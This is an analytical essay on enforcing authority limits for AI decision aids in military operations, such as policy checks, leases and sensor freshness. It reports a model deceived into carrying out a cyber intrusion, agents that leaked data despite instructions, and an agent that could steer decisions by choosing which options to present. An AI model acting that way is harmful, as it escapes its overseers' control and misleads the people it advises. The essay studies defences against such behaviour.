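A right to request help does not become a right to command. In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), one robot may be allowed to request help from a second, and the second from a third, without the first gaining any authority over the third. Each link needs its own check. If the watch officer may ask a pilot launch for help, and the launch's skipper may ask a tug, the officer still can't order the tug to block the channel. If authority passed along the chain automatically, anyone could take an action they weren't authorized to take by going through an intermediary who has that authority.

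### Languages for the rules

Attribute-based policies permit or deny a request based on properties of the requester, the action, the target and the circumstances. XACML, Cedar and Rego are languages for writing them. Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, and a single matching prohibition overrides all permissions. The port envelope suits this style because most of its fields compare a value with a limit. Delegation fits less well, since the decision can depend on a chain of grants of any length.

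Datalog, a logic language from database research, handles chains by recursion:

```
may_order(X, A) :- root_authority(X, A).
may_order(Y, A) :- may_order(X, A), may_delegate(X, A), delegated(X, Y, A).
```

The first line means that X may order action A if X holds original authority for it. The second means that Y may order A if someone who may both order and delegate A has delegated it to Y. Without the middle condition, which requires permission to delegate, anyone who received the authority could pass it on. Basic Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts, which is useful when people are waiting for the check. It has no arithmetic, so rules that involve distances or budgets need an extended version.

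The third approach starts from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and the relations between them. The best-known military example is KAoS, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida. Its developers worked with the Army Research Laboratory in the 2000s to apply it to tactical networks. *Regulating the Exchange of Tactical Military Information*, by Bunch, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes how KAoS controlled the sharing of friendly forces' positions. Its vocabulary drew on a US standard with about 1,500 classes of map symbol, so a rule about armoured ground vehicles automatically covered tanks.

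Staff built the rules in restricted English by choosing terms from menus. One rule let US forces send tracking data to British forces less than five kilometres away, which could help prevent friendly fire. Others required the sender to get an intelligence officer's approval, blur the details or delay the message. KAoS could also flag potential conflicts when someone wrote a rule. Each node kept a local copy of the rules so that checks continued when links failed. The work showed that fairly detailed military policy can be readable and enforceable. However, the rules governed messages, and wrongly releasing a position is a different kind of error from wrongly authorizing an attack.

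*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) proposes a similar model of rules of engagement that would show a user which rules apply to what the sensors have found. The software must first match sensor data to classes such as "civilian" or "wounded", so a classification error would bring up the wrong rule.

The languages also differ in how they treat missing facts. Datalog systems with negation usually treat anything absent from the database as false. Such a system would treat an unidentified vessel as not being a warship and permit its interception under the wording in the envelope above, "any surface vessel except warships". An ontology reasoner typically treats whether the vessel is a warship as unknown. In either case, it is safer to limit the targets to vessels that the watch has positively identified as neither warships nor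 rescue vessels, and to refer the rest to a person.

### The ethical governor and mission constraints

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with US Army funding, built a prototype called the ethical governor. It sat between a simulated drone's control software and its weapons. Each constraint had a logical form, a plain description and a type, either prohibition or obligation. The governor blocked a lethal action if any prohibition applied, or if no obligation called for the action. If an action passed both tests, the governor searched the available weapons and release points for the option with the least expected harm to civilians and buildings.

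In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a permitted zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but could still have killed the people in the taxi. The prototype showed that software can apply written prohibitions to a proposed attack and report which one stopped it. The design assumed accurate identification, so the prototype did not test whether a drone could recognise the soldiers, the cemetery or the taxi. The weapon effects were also hypothetical. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department intended to use the prototype.

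Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) at the Naval Postgraduate School in California took a simpler approach in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*. They wrote missions for robot submarines as phases that either succeed or fail, such as searching an area or meeting another vehicle. They attached yes-or-no constraints to the phases, such as staying outside a hazardous area, and treated a violation as a failed phase. A submarine that met a legal or moral restriction would abort or refer the decision to its commander.

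Each phase has two outcomes, so a plan of five phases without loops has at most 32 sequences, and a person can test them all before the mission. In the published tests, a person stepped through the logic, typed in the answer to each question and saw the mission stop where it should. Whether sensors could answer those questions was not tested. Brutzman and colleagues also chose a favourable setting, underwater, where there are few civilians. Their approach suits decision support better than the governor does, because it produces a rule set that a commander can read and test before accepting responsibility for it.

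### What resists encoding

Brutzman and colleagues require every constraint to have a determinable answer, but they describe proportionality as vaguely defined and hard to quantify, so by their own standard it can't be a constraint. The governor did encode proportionality, using a table that set military necessity, scored from one to five, against four levels of collateral damage. At a necessity score of two, the table allowed low damage and forbade medium damage. The table makes the check consistent, but it only applies the legal judgment someone makes when they score a convoy as two and count the people in a taxi as "low" damage.

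A better use of rules is to set a limit stricter than the law. For instance, an envelope could refer any attack expected to kill a civilian to a senior commander. If an attack passed this check, the person approving it would still have to decide whether it was proportionate. Referrals would cause delays, so some lawful attacks would come too late.

Hostile intent is difficult for a machine to check because it is a state of mind, and sensors record only behaviour. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules of engagement for a checkpoint. One forbids force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another makes defensive monitoring the default when intent is ambiguous, which protects harmless people but also gives an attacker more time. None of the rules defines hostile intent. A team could list indicators such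 as high speed, a direct course and radio silence, but a smuggler or a fisherman with a broken radio might show all three, and an attacker who learned the list could avoid them. The indicators are therefore useful for deciding when to alert a person, but they are much weaker grounds for permitting force.

A commander's purpose is hard to encode because much of it is never written down. Suppose the fictional duty commander wants a quiet night because talks with a neighbouring state open in the morning. Intercepting four of that state's fishing boats would satisfy every field in the envelope but defeat that purpose. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue for building intent into the software as constraints and weights, so that it shapes every step before the final approval. But weights can only express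 a purpose that someone has stated, and the article reports no tests. A more modest remedy is to ask the commander to add a sentence of purpose to the order and to show that sentence to the watch officer beside each recommendation, so that a person interprets it.

### When coalition partners' rules conflict

Coalition partners often operate under different rules of engagement, with national restrictions known as caveats. Suppose an allied state lends the fictional port a second patrol boat, whose crew is not allowed to stop fishing vessels. The simplest solution is to apply both states' rules and forbid any action that either state prohibits. The allied boat can then intercept a cargo ship but not a trawler, and the watch officer needs to see this restriction before choosing which boat to send.

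Contradictory duties are worse. If one state requires a warning flare before a boarding and the other forbids flares near tankers, no joint boarding near a tanker can satisfy both. Software like KAoS can find such a conflict when someone writes the rules, and it usually resolves the conflict by giving one rule priority. An administrator can't make that choice between sovereign states, so the governments have to settle it beforehand or accept that the program will refuse.

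*Policy Cards* (2025) describes a machine-readable format for limits on AI agents and includes a sample card for a coalition drone-planning assistant. The card prohibits autonomous attacks and refers target designations to a person. This shows that several nations' rules can fit in one format, but making the rules agree is harder. States may also attach different meanings to a shared term such as "hostile intent", and a program that compares only the words would miss the difference.

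Partners may not want to reveal their rules. In Qin and colleagues' scheme, each robot checks a request against its own policy, so a partner could in principle answer "allow", "deny" or "review" without disclosing why. Blycha and colleagues would instead record the caveats in an agreement, and both states' checking software would apply the same version of it. This prevents either side from using an outdated caveat but requires partners to disclose more.

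Choosing which national rules to load can be difficult. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, a US Air Force research question, asks what legally defines the nationality of an autonomous system when a coalition keeps recombining sensors, decision-makers and weapons. A similar problem arises in decision support whenever one state's software recommends an action to another state's officer. Each state is responsible for the conduct of its own forces, so the envelope should at least include the rules of the state whose crew will act.

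## Checking authorization at the moment of action

An authority envelope limits people and software only if something checks each request against it before the request takes effect. Designs for AI agents usually split this work between two programs. A policy decision point compares the request with the rules and returns a verdict. A policy enforcement point intercepts the request and allows or blocks the action.

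### From request to effect

Suppose the watch officer at the fictional port accepts a recommendation to intercept a motorboat. The order then goes through four steps:

1. The aid drafts a request that names the vessel, the action and the officer who approved it, and sends it to the enforcement point. This runs on the computer that transmits orders to the patrol boat.
2. The enforcement point forwards the request to the decision point, along with the time, the watch roster and the latest sensor readings.
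3. The decision point checks the request against the envelope and returns a verdict with a reason.
4. If the verdict is yes, the enforcement point confirms that the authority behind it is still current and transmits the order.

The aid has no credentials for the transmitter, so it can't bypass the earlier steps. The enforcement point should also get readings directly from the sensors. If the aid reported the age of its own data, a fault in the aid could corrupt both the recommendation and the check.

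A developer could instead put the limits inside the model, through training or written instructions. This is worth doing as a first layer, but whatever misleads a model about its situation can also mislead it about its permissions. Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, gave an example in a June article for West Point's Modern War Institute. In a cyberattack made public in November 2025, state-linked attackers told a model the task was an authorized defensive exercise, and the model carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations.

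Models also accept dangerous tasks when nobody is deceiving them. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which even the most safety-conscious robot planner rejected only 10 per cent of hazardous tasks. The paper traces the outside check to the Simplex architecture in control engineering, where a simple, well-verified controller can override a more capable but less verified one. Armed forces have a further reason to prefer an outside check, because they often can't inspect a supplier's model but can still test the check and change its rules without altering the model.

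The check covers only orders that pass through it. At the port, the officer can also call the patrol boat by radio, and probably should be able to in an emergency. The crew therefore need a standing instruction to ask for an authorization number when an interception order comes by voice.

### Scaling authority to the stakes

Oktenli addresses the gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. US policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't supply a mechanism for guaranteeing it. If a system acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can react, in practice nobody authorized the action, though the commander is still accountable for it.

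The proposed remedy has three parts. The binding check sits outside the model, preferably anchored in hardware the system does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits a limited time for authorization and aborts if none arrives. The authority it needs depends on what the action would affect. A system might reposition a sensor by itself, but a strike near civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. The system also moves towards requiring human approval when trust in its inputs drops or when a proposed action doesn't match its own assessment.

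This leaves the operator with four outcomes: act, hand to a person, hold or abort. At the port they might work as follows:

| Request (fictional) | Circumstances | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a shore camera towards an unidentified boat | Harmless and easy to reverse | Act |
| Intercept a vessel that is broadcasting a ferry's identity | The camera shows a much smaller hull | Hand to a person, here the duty commander |
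| Intercept a boat six miles out | Its last position is 41 seconds old and the limit is 30, but the radar should update shortly | Hold |
| The same interception | No update arrives within the waiting period | Abort |

Oktenli presents the three parts as answers to three gaps, but one gap remains. Scaling authority to the target doesn't prevent a series of harmless-looking steps from adding up to serious harm if the program still checks each step separately. The article also doesn't test the idea. Its examples are mostly weapons and cyber agents, though *The Army Is Connecting Its Apps. Who Authorizes Their Actions?* (Oktenli, 2026) discusses an AI-assisted planning tool in a brigade staff.

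The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes a different way to scale authority. Commanders would tie levels of autonomy to a system's certified capabilities and to areas of the battlefield that they have temporarily classified by risk. Most of the human judgment would then come before the engagement, which suits a war like Ukraine's, where links fail and operators have little attention to spare. This approach suits a busy harbour less well, because a map of risk areas can't show that a particular boat in a high-risk area is a late ferry.

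Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026) reports that a governance board at the command decides, task by task, whether an AI agent may work unsupervised. In October the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that all work still had a human in the loop. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command plans to give agents more autonomy as they demonstrate their capabilities. Eubank gave no threshold for this in the remarks Ceder quotes. There will be pressure to set it low, since Eubank also said that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, people checking the output must either review only a sample or slow the work down.

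### Standing authority and permission for one request

In the port envelope, the officer's authority stays the same all night unless headquarters changes it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that an AI agent's authority should also shrink when the evidence that justified it stops applying. In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

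- Evidence e counts at time t only if Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X) are both true.
- A_eff = F(A_max, X, E, C, P), where A_eff ⪯ A_max.
- Authorize(q) = G(q, A_eff, B), which returns permit, deny, hold or escalate.

X is the current state of the system and its surroundings, E is the evidence that counts, and C is the set of claims that this evidence supports. P is the responsible party's policy. A_max is the maximum authority a commander has declared, and A_eff is the part of that authority justified now. The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect than". The second line sets standing authority, and the third gives the decision on a single request q, using any conditions B specific to that request, such as an approval.

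Suppose the navy lets the fictional aid fly the camera drone by itself, based on trials in visibility above one nautical mile, and then fog reduces visibility below that. The aid has not changed and the trial results are still valid, but they don't cover these conditions, so they no longer support the claim that the aid can fly the drone safely. Under the navy's policy, the aid may then only suggest where the drone should look, and a person flies it. For a function that was already advisory, such as ranking vessels, the equivalent restriction would be to show the tracks without a ranking.

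A request can fail even when standing authority is intact. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, but an $8,000 order must wait for a compliance clearance that hasn't arrived. At the port, an interception could likewise fall within the envelope but still need the duty commander's approval.

Authority can also change between the verdict and the effect. Shajari handles this with an authority epoch, a counter that goes up by one with every change to A_eff. Each authorization carries the epoch in which it was issued, and the enforcement point rejects it if the current epoch is different. Suppose the officer gets permission for an interception at 22:10, in epoch 7, but the patrol boat is refuelling and the order waits in a queue. At 22:12 headquarters limits the watch to hailing, which starts epoch 8. When the boat is ready at 22:14, the enforcement point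 rejects the order and the officer has to ask again. If headquarters had withdrawn only its approval for that one vessel, the envelope and the epoch would have stayed the same. The model includes an optional second counter for such cases, but the prototype does not implement it.

Shajari tested the prototype on a simulated trading system. In one scenario, the market moved into conditions the agent had not been evaluated for, while the agent itself stayed the same. The agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it could propose orders only for simulated trading, with human approval. It regained its authority when normal conditions returned. A more risk-tolerant policy, given the same evidence, kept live trading with a limit of $5,000. In another scenario, the gateway rejected an order from an earlier epoch before it reached the simulated broker. Changing the dashboard's colour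 theme correctly had no effect on the agent's authority.

These are scripted scenarios in one domain, and Shajari had told the software in advance which evidence depended on which conditions. They show that the logic does what its designer intended, but not that the system would detect a change nobody had listed, which matters because an epoch can't advance until something has observed the change. Shajari also assumes that nobody is forging or suppressing the evidence, which is a large assumption in a war.

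The protection also depends on when the last check happens. If it happens when the officer presses the button, the system can miss a change in authorization while the order is queued. Checking just before transmission leaves only a short gap. Once the crew have their order, no counter can recall it, so somebody has to send a new one. Qin and colleagues tested what continuous monitoring adds in 1,000 randomised simulated robot trials. Their framework intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorized actions, but competing filters that checked actions beforehand did equally well. When conditions drifted during a task, monitoring reduced unsafe continuation from 100 to 22.2 per cent of cases.

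A system should probably regain authority more slowly than it loses it. In an August article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli warned that full permission can return as soon as one reading recovers, for instance when a target track steadies for a few seconds. Shajari suggests cool-down periods for the same reason. In patchy fog, the fictional aid might have to wait for twenty minutes of clear air before flying the drone again.

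### Checking a sequence of steps

To stop one officer from both correcting a vessel's identity and approving an interception based on that correction, the program needs a record of earlier steps and what each one depended on.

FORGE, a monitor for AI agents, keeps such a record as a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). Before an agent acts, FORGE traces the arrows back from the proposed action and applies Datalog rules to everything it finds. As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission. In the paper's main example, an agent reads a document from an outside company, reads a confidential file and then tries to email an external address. Each step can be legitimate on its own, but FORGE blocks the email because it depends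 on both an untrusted source and confidential information.

The port rule could take the same form:

```
corrected(E) :- manual_identity_change(E).
corrected(E) :- depends_on(E, F), corrected(F).
deny(A) :- interception(A), corrected(A), not second_approver(A).
```

The first line marks a manual change of identity, and the second passes the mark to everything that depends on that change, however many steps later. The third denies a marked interception unless someone other than the person who made the change has also approved it. A rule that checked only the final request would miss the change, because the request would show a vessel with a settled identity and an approval from the officer on duty.

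Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without FORGE in several settings:

| Test | Violations without → with | Tasks completed without → with | Mean time without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent with classified files, 5 trials | Leaks in 5 → 0 trials | 5 → 5 | 5.3 s → 7.6–11.1 s |
| Agents searching US drug-label data, 15 trials | 40 → 0 unauthorized look-ups | 15 → 15 | 59.4 s → 67.3 s |
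| Airline customer service, 50 tasks | Not reported as a rate | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 s → 70.7 s |
| Retail customer service, 114 tasks | Not reported as a rate | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 s → 63.6 s |
| AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on office agents | Successful attacks 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 s → 7.7 s |

In the email test, the agent without FORGE was instructed in writing not to leak data but leaked it every time. That supports putting the check outside the model, though the agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and a current model might not have leaked the data. AgentDojo provides much better evidence, with 949 attacked runs and 97 ordinary tasks repeated five times. It also shows the main drawback, which is that the rules blocked legitimate work along with the attacks, so the agents completed 21 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. A stricter policy in the same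 monitor cut successful attacks slightly further, to 0.6 per cent, but the agents then completed only 33.2 per cent of ordinary tasks.

In the customer-service tests, by contrast, success rose because FORGE returns a reason with each refusal, so the agent can often correct its mistake and try again. The gain was largest in the airline tasks, although one of the three models did slightly worse there with FORGE than without it. The median check took less than a millisecond. Most of the extra time in the drug-label test came from agents obtaining approval after a refusal and repeating the request.

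Palumbo and colleagues' monitor can guarantee that a forbidden action never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through it and the recorded facts are true. Extra arrows in the graph only make the monitor stricter, but if arrows are missing, it checks an incomplete history. In the AgentDojo deployment, the monitor did not check the agent's final written answer, and all the attacks whose effects it failed to stop worked through that answer. This is a serious gap for a decision support tool, because its main output is what it tells the officer.

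### What the tool leaves off the list

A list of recommendations can mislead even when each one complies with the rules. If the fictional aid leaves out hailing and the officer chooses interception, the decision point correctly permits it. None of the checks described so far would detect that a less forceful option was available.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this influence selection power. If Y is the set of all admissible options, a tool shows a person some subset S. It can steer the decision by leaving options out of S, by ordering them or by describing some more persuasively than others. Each option in S can pass every rule and the outcomes can still differ systematically from what the institution wanted. Rules at the end of the process miss this because they test the members of S and never compare S with Y.

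The concern is practical for armed forces because the Pentagon's Agent Network will start with military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Who Holds the Reins?* treats control over how choices are structured as part of a commander's cognitive autonomy. A badly chosen formula or a missing input can take away some of that control, even if the tool has no hidden motive.

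De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, at the bank Santander, let the agent reason freely but don't let it choose which options to show. A separate component generates the candidates, and another reduces them to a shortlist under fixed rules. The process can also return "no action", so the system doesn't have to put forward the best of several bad options. In simulated financial scenarios, the design stopped an adversarial agent from guaranteeing the outcome, but the agent could still make some options more likely to appear. The design relies partly on randomness that the agent can't predict. That would be awkward in a watch room, where officers and investigators expect the same situation to produce the same list.

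The fictional port has few possible actions, so a simpler method would work. A program outside the model could build the list from the envelope, and the model could only rank it. The rules might be:

- The list always includes every action that the officer has authority to order, as well as continued watching and referral to headquarters.
- An action that is currently impossible stays on the list with the reason, such as "patrol boat refuelling".
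- The aid can't place a more forceful action above a less forceful one without showing why the milder one would fail.
- Any unidentified vessel within three miles of the entrance appears on the screen whatever its rank.

The last rule is needed because selection also applies to vessels. On a busy night, the ranking effectively decides which ones get less attention.

A staff planning a division's attack can't list every possible plan. It could instead require at least one option from each of several categories, including delay and no attack, and have a planner add an option before seeing the tool's list. This would make a systematic omission easier to notice, but it would not prove that the list includes the best plan, and the staff would have more to read.

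### Errors, delays and referrals

The check can apply a correct rule to wrong facts. If the radar and the camera both misplace a boat, the decision point will approve an interception in the wrong place and record it as compliant. The envelope requires two independent sensors, which reduces this risk by an amount that depends on which sources of error they share. Suppose two sensors each misplace a vessel 2 per cent of the time. If their faults are unrelated, both are wrong together 0.04 per cent of the time. If half of each sensor's faults come from a shared clock, the figure is about 1 per cent, or 25 times as high. A "permit" verdict therefore does not confirm that the facts are right, though this is no reason to remove the check, since a wrong input would do at least as much harm without it.

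Computing adds negligible delay. Shajari measured 3.6 microseconds to recalculate an agent's authority, excluding networks and databases, and even the longer times reported by Palumbo and colleagues are far too short to matter for a boat. Waiting for people takes much longer. A three-minute referral would use up most of the four minutes the officer has after a late detection. For this reason, Oktenli would pause only high-stakes actions and let the rest run at machine speed. Headquarters can also decide some cases in advance, for instance by authorizing interception of any boat that ignores two hails and comes within three miles.

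Defaulting to inaction treats doing nothing as safe, even when it may let an attacker through. Let p be the probability that a vessel is hostile, M the loss from failing to act against an attacker and W the loss from acting against a harmless crew. Acting has the lower expected loss when p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + M). To use invented numbers, if M is 999 and W is 1 for a needless hail, the officer should hail whenever p is above 0.1 per cent. If W is 111 for a needless interception, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. Because the threshold depends on the action, using one default for every action is a mistake. The port could default to hailing, sounding an alarm and moving the patrol boat closer, and default to inaction only for steps that nobody can undo. The formula can't justify an attack, since the legal duty of precaution applies whatever the expected losses.

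Cautious rules also produce more referrals. Suppose the fictional watch makes 200 requests in a twelve-hour night and each referral takes the duty commander three minutes. If the program refers 10 per cent of requests, the commander spends an hour on referrals. At 50 per cent, this rises to five hours, and a tired commander may start approving requests without reading them, which recreates the hazard the check was meant to prevent.

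Many of these cases don't need a person. In the customer-service tests, agents could fix many refused requests themselves once they knew the reason, and the aid could do the same by waiting for a fresh radar position. A person still needs to judge conflicting identities and unusual targets. If there are still too many of those cases, headquarters can widen the watch officer's authority for the types of request it almost always approves. It should first check a sample of those approvals against what the vessels turned out to be, because a high approval rate could also mean that nobody was reading the requests.

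## Keeping authority and data valid under jamming and deception

A watch officer can refer a case to headquarters only while headquarters can answer. The checks at the fictional port also depend on the watch room being told when an order is withdrawn, and on sensor reports being recent and genuine. An attacker with a jammer and a false transponder could make all of these conditions fail in one night.

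False positions and identities are harder to notice than missing ones, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. If the aid's main model runs in a distant data centre, jamming may also force a smaller model in the watch room to take over, and it will make different mistakes from the model the navy tested.

### How links fail

Military radios lose few messages when nobody interferes with them. In the trials in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025), tactical radios between a commander and a control station for unmanned vehicles lost an average of 1.29 per cent of messages in the direction with the most losses.

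Performance can collapse suddenly under interference. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) evaluates aircraft that broadcast their intentions to their neighbours, where each message has a deadline of a quarter of a second. At most 0.55 per cent of messages missed the deadline under moderate impairment, but between 76 and 91 per cent missed it under severe impairment. A team that tested a tool only under moderate impairment could wrongly conclude that delay doesn't matter.

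The war in Ukraine shows how common severe jamming is. In 2023 the British think tank RUSI estimated that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front, and that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month (Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*). Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, now credits jamming with neutralising more than half of Russian aerial targets (*More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems*). He is responsible for that work and gives no method for the figure.

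GMLRS is a guided rocket that relies partly on satellite navigation. According to Ukrainian military data given to RUSI, the share of these rockets that hit their targets fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025 (Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*). Jamming explains only part of the fall, because Russian air defences also got better at shooting the rockets down.

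A supplier's decision can also disable a link. In October Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite service, stopped working in Ukraine on terminals moving at 160 kilometres an hour or faster. Elon Musk, who owns the operator SpaceX, said he had ordered the restriction. Ukraine's interceptor drones largely depend on Starshield to catch jet-powered Russian drones, yet the interception rate fell only from 77 to about 74 per cent between 14 and 24 October. Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026) attributes the estimate to the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. Ukraine could also intercept the drones by other means, including F-16 fighters, though these cost more and put pilots at risk.

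Other missions suffered more. Two sources in the Ukrainian military leadership said Starshield disruptions had increased their drone losses and forced them to cancel some planned strikes (UA.NEWS's *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel the Russian Federation's offensive* (2026)). SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine in February, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) found that this was already weakening Russia's ability to hit supply routes at longer ranges. The damage from a lost link seems to depend mostly on whether a unit has another way to do the job.

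### Leases and the delay in withdrawing authority

A lease is delegated authority that expires at a set time unless the holder renews it. At the port, the watch room's computer could renew the night's envelope every few seconds while the link works. After the link fails, the last renewal would remain valid for a fixed period, and then the enforcement point would reject new orders under it.

Suppose outages last 10 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, which means that an outage is no more likely to end in the next minute if it has already lasted a long time. The probability that an outage outlasts a lease of L minutes is then e^(−L/10):

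| Lease | Outages in which it lapses | Average time without authority per outage | Longest time that withdrawn authority can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 61% | 6.1 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 3.7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 14% | 1.4 minutes | 20 minutes |

A longer lease lets the watch keep working through more outages. However, if headquarters withdraws its authority just after the link fails, the watch can go on intercepting vessels for up to 20 minutes.

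To choose how long the watch should keep its authority, let W be the harm from each minute in which it holds authority that headquarters has withdrawn, and M the harm from each minute in which it lacks authority that headquarters would still give it. Keeping the authority makes sense while p × W < (1 − p) × M, where p is the probability that headquarters has withdrawn it by now. If headquarters withdraws authority at random, once every 600 minutes on average, this condition holds for the first 600 × ln(1 + M/W) minutes.

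The ratios in this example are invented. If holding withdrawn authority to intercept is 100 times as bad as lacking valid authority, the lease should last about six minutes. If lacking valid authority to hail is three times as bad as holding it after withdrawal, the formula gives a lease of nearly 14 hours, so the officer could keep that authority all night.

The formula omits the average length of an outage because that affects how often the watch loses its authority, but not when keeping it becomes too risky. The formula assumes that withdrawals are unrelated to outages. An enemy who jams the link just as the situation changes would make a withdrawal during an outage more likely, which is a reason for shorter leases.

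Time limits alone are a poor control on fast software. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) shows that the possible harm under a time limit grows with the number of actions per minute, whereas a limit on uses caps the harm at any speed. During a 20-minute lease, a watch team that orders an interception every five minutes could order four, while a software agent that redirects cameras 100 times a minute could act 2,000 times. The port envelope's limit of four interceptions therefore still matters when the lease is short, and the authority should end when either limit is reached.

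A lease also needs a trustworthy clock. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (2026), a security design for disconnected military sensors, covers an attacker who captures a device and sets its clock back to revive expired authority. Its main defence is a security-chip counter that can only increase. A flat battery can also set the clock back by resetting the date to 1970. The design therefore treats any date before the start of the mission as a sign of tampering, and the device stops acting autonomously.

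### When authority goes stale

Fernandez (2026) argues in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* that if the world around a system changes continuously, the system will eventually act without valid authority unless it recomputes that authority each time it acts. In the proof, the authority is valid at time t₀, but the facts behind it no longer hold by a later time t₁. A system that hasn't checked again still treats the authority as valid and acts on it.

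This is a useful warning, but the proof assumes most of its conclusion. For the failure to occur, some change must remove a fact that the authority depends on, and the system must then act. Continuous change alone isn't enough, since the tide in the harbour changes all night without affecting whether the officer may stop a boat. The theorem also gives no estimate of how soon the failure will happen. A lease that expires before the relevant fact changes would prevent it without any recomputation.

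Recomputing authority also requires current facts, so Fernandez adds a third outcome, halt, alongside execute and deny. A halt resembles the hold at the port. For example, an agent that is too uncertain about an account's risk level to make a payment looks for better information and tries again. Separating halt from deny is sensible because a denied officer needs new authority, while a halted one needs a missing fact.

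During an outage, the watch at the port can't tell whether headquarters has withdrawn its authority. Shajari's epoch counter doesn't help, because news of a new epoch can't arrive either. A strict reading of Fernandez would require the watch to halt as soon as the link failed, which is equivalent to a lease of zero minutes.

*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) takes this strict position for business software. Work pauses when the central authority is unreachable, because acting on a stored copy "trades a visible outage for silent institutional divergence". For example, two offices could each spend the same budget without either noticing. Pausing works well if it only delays a payment.

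Fernandez goes further and considers halting always preferable in safety-critical systems, but accepts that a system may halt indefinitely if it never recovers the missing facts. That rule doesn't suit a tool meant to warn of attacks, because missing an attack is also a safety failure. With a lease, the commander accepts in advance the risk that a withdrawal of authority won't reach the system, and limits how long that risk lasts.

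### Decision age

Valid authority is little help if the evidence behind a decision is old. Decision age is the age of that evidence when the decision is made. In *Decision Age*, Monzon Baeza (2026) works out how it depends on the rule for combining sensors.

If a sensor observes the scene every P seconds and its reports take d seconds to arrive, the latest information is d seconds old when a report arrives and d + P seconds old just before the next one. At a random moment, its age is equally likely to be anywhere between those values.

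Now take n sensors of this kind, with unrelated timing. Their ages are like n random points on a line of length P, which divide the line into n + 1 gaps of the same average length, P/(n + 1). If a rule requires reports from k sensors, the k-th freshest report completes the evidence, and on average it lies k gaps along the line. The mean decision age is therefore:

d + Pk/(n + 1)

For three sensors with P = 60 seconds and d = 5 seconds, this gives:

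| Sensors that must agree | Mean decision age | Share of the time the evidence is under 30 seconds old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 20 seconds | 80% |
| 2 of 3 | 35 seconds | 38% |
| 3 of 3 | 50 seconds | 7% |

Requiring corroboration from more sensors makes the evidence older because the decision has to wait for slower reports. Under a three-sensor rule, the evidence is as old as the oldest of the three reports, whereas a one-sensor rule can use the latest report. The port envelope requires a position less than 30 seconds old from two independent sensors. With sensors this slow, the watch could meet that condition only 38 per cent of the time.

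Adding sensors does no harm unless the rule also requires them to agree. With five of these sensors and a rule that still requires two to agree, the mean age falls from 35 to 25 seconds.

Real sensors report at different rates. For any rule, staff can list each combination of sensors that would satisfy it and find the age of the oldest report in each combination. The decision age is the smallest of those ages.

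Monzon Baeza applies this to a hypothetical port approach with six sources, whose reporting intervals range from 1.5 seconds for a daylight camera to 10 seconds for ships' transponders. Two of the intervals come from public specifications and four are design choices. The evidence counts as too old after 6.49 seconds, the time a craft at about 30 knots takes to cover 100 metres. The mean decision age rises from 0.75 seconds when one source is enough to 7.10 seconds when all six must report. The evidence is never too old when up to four sources are required, but it is too old 14 per cent of the time with five and 62 per cent with six.

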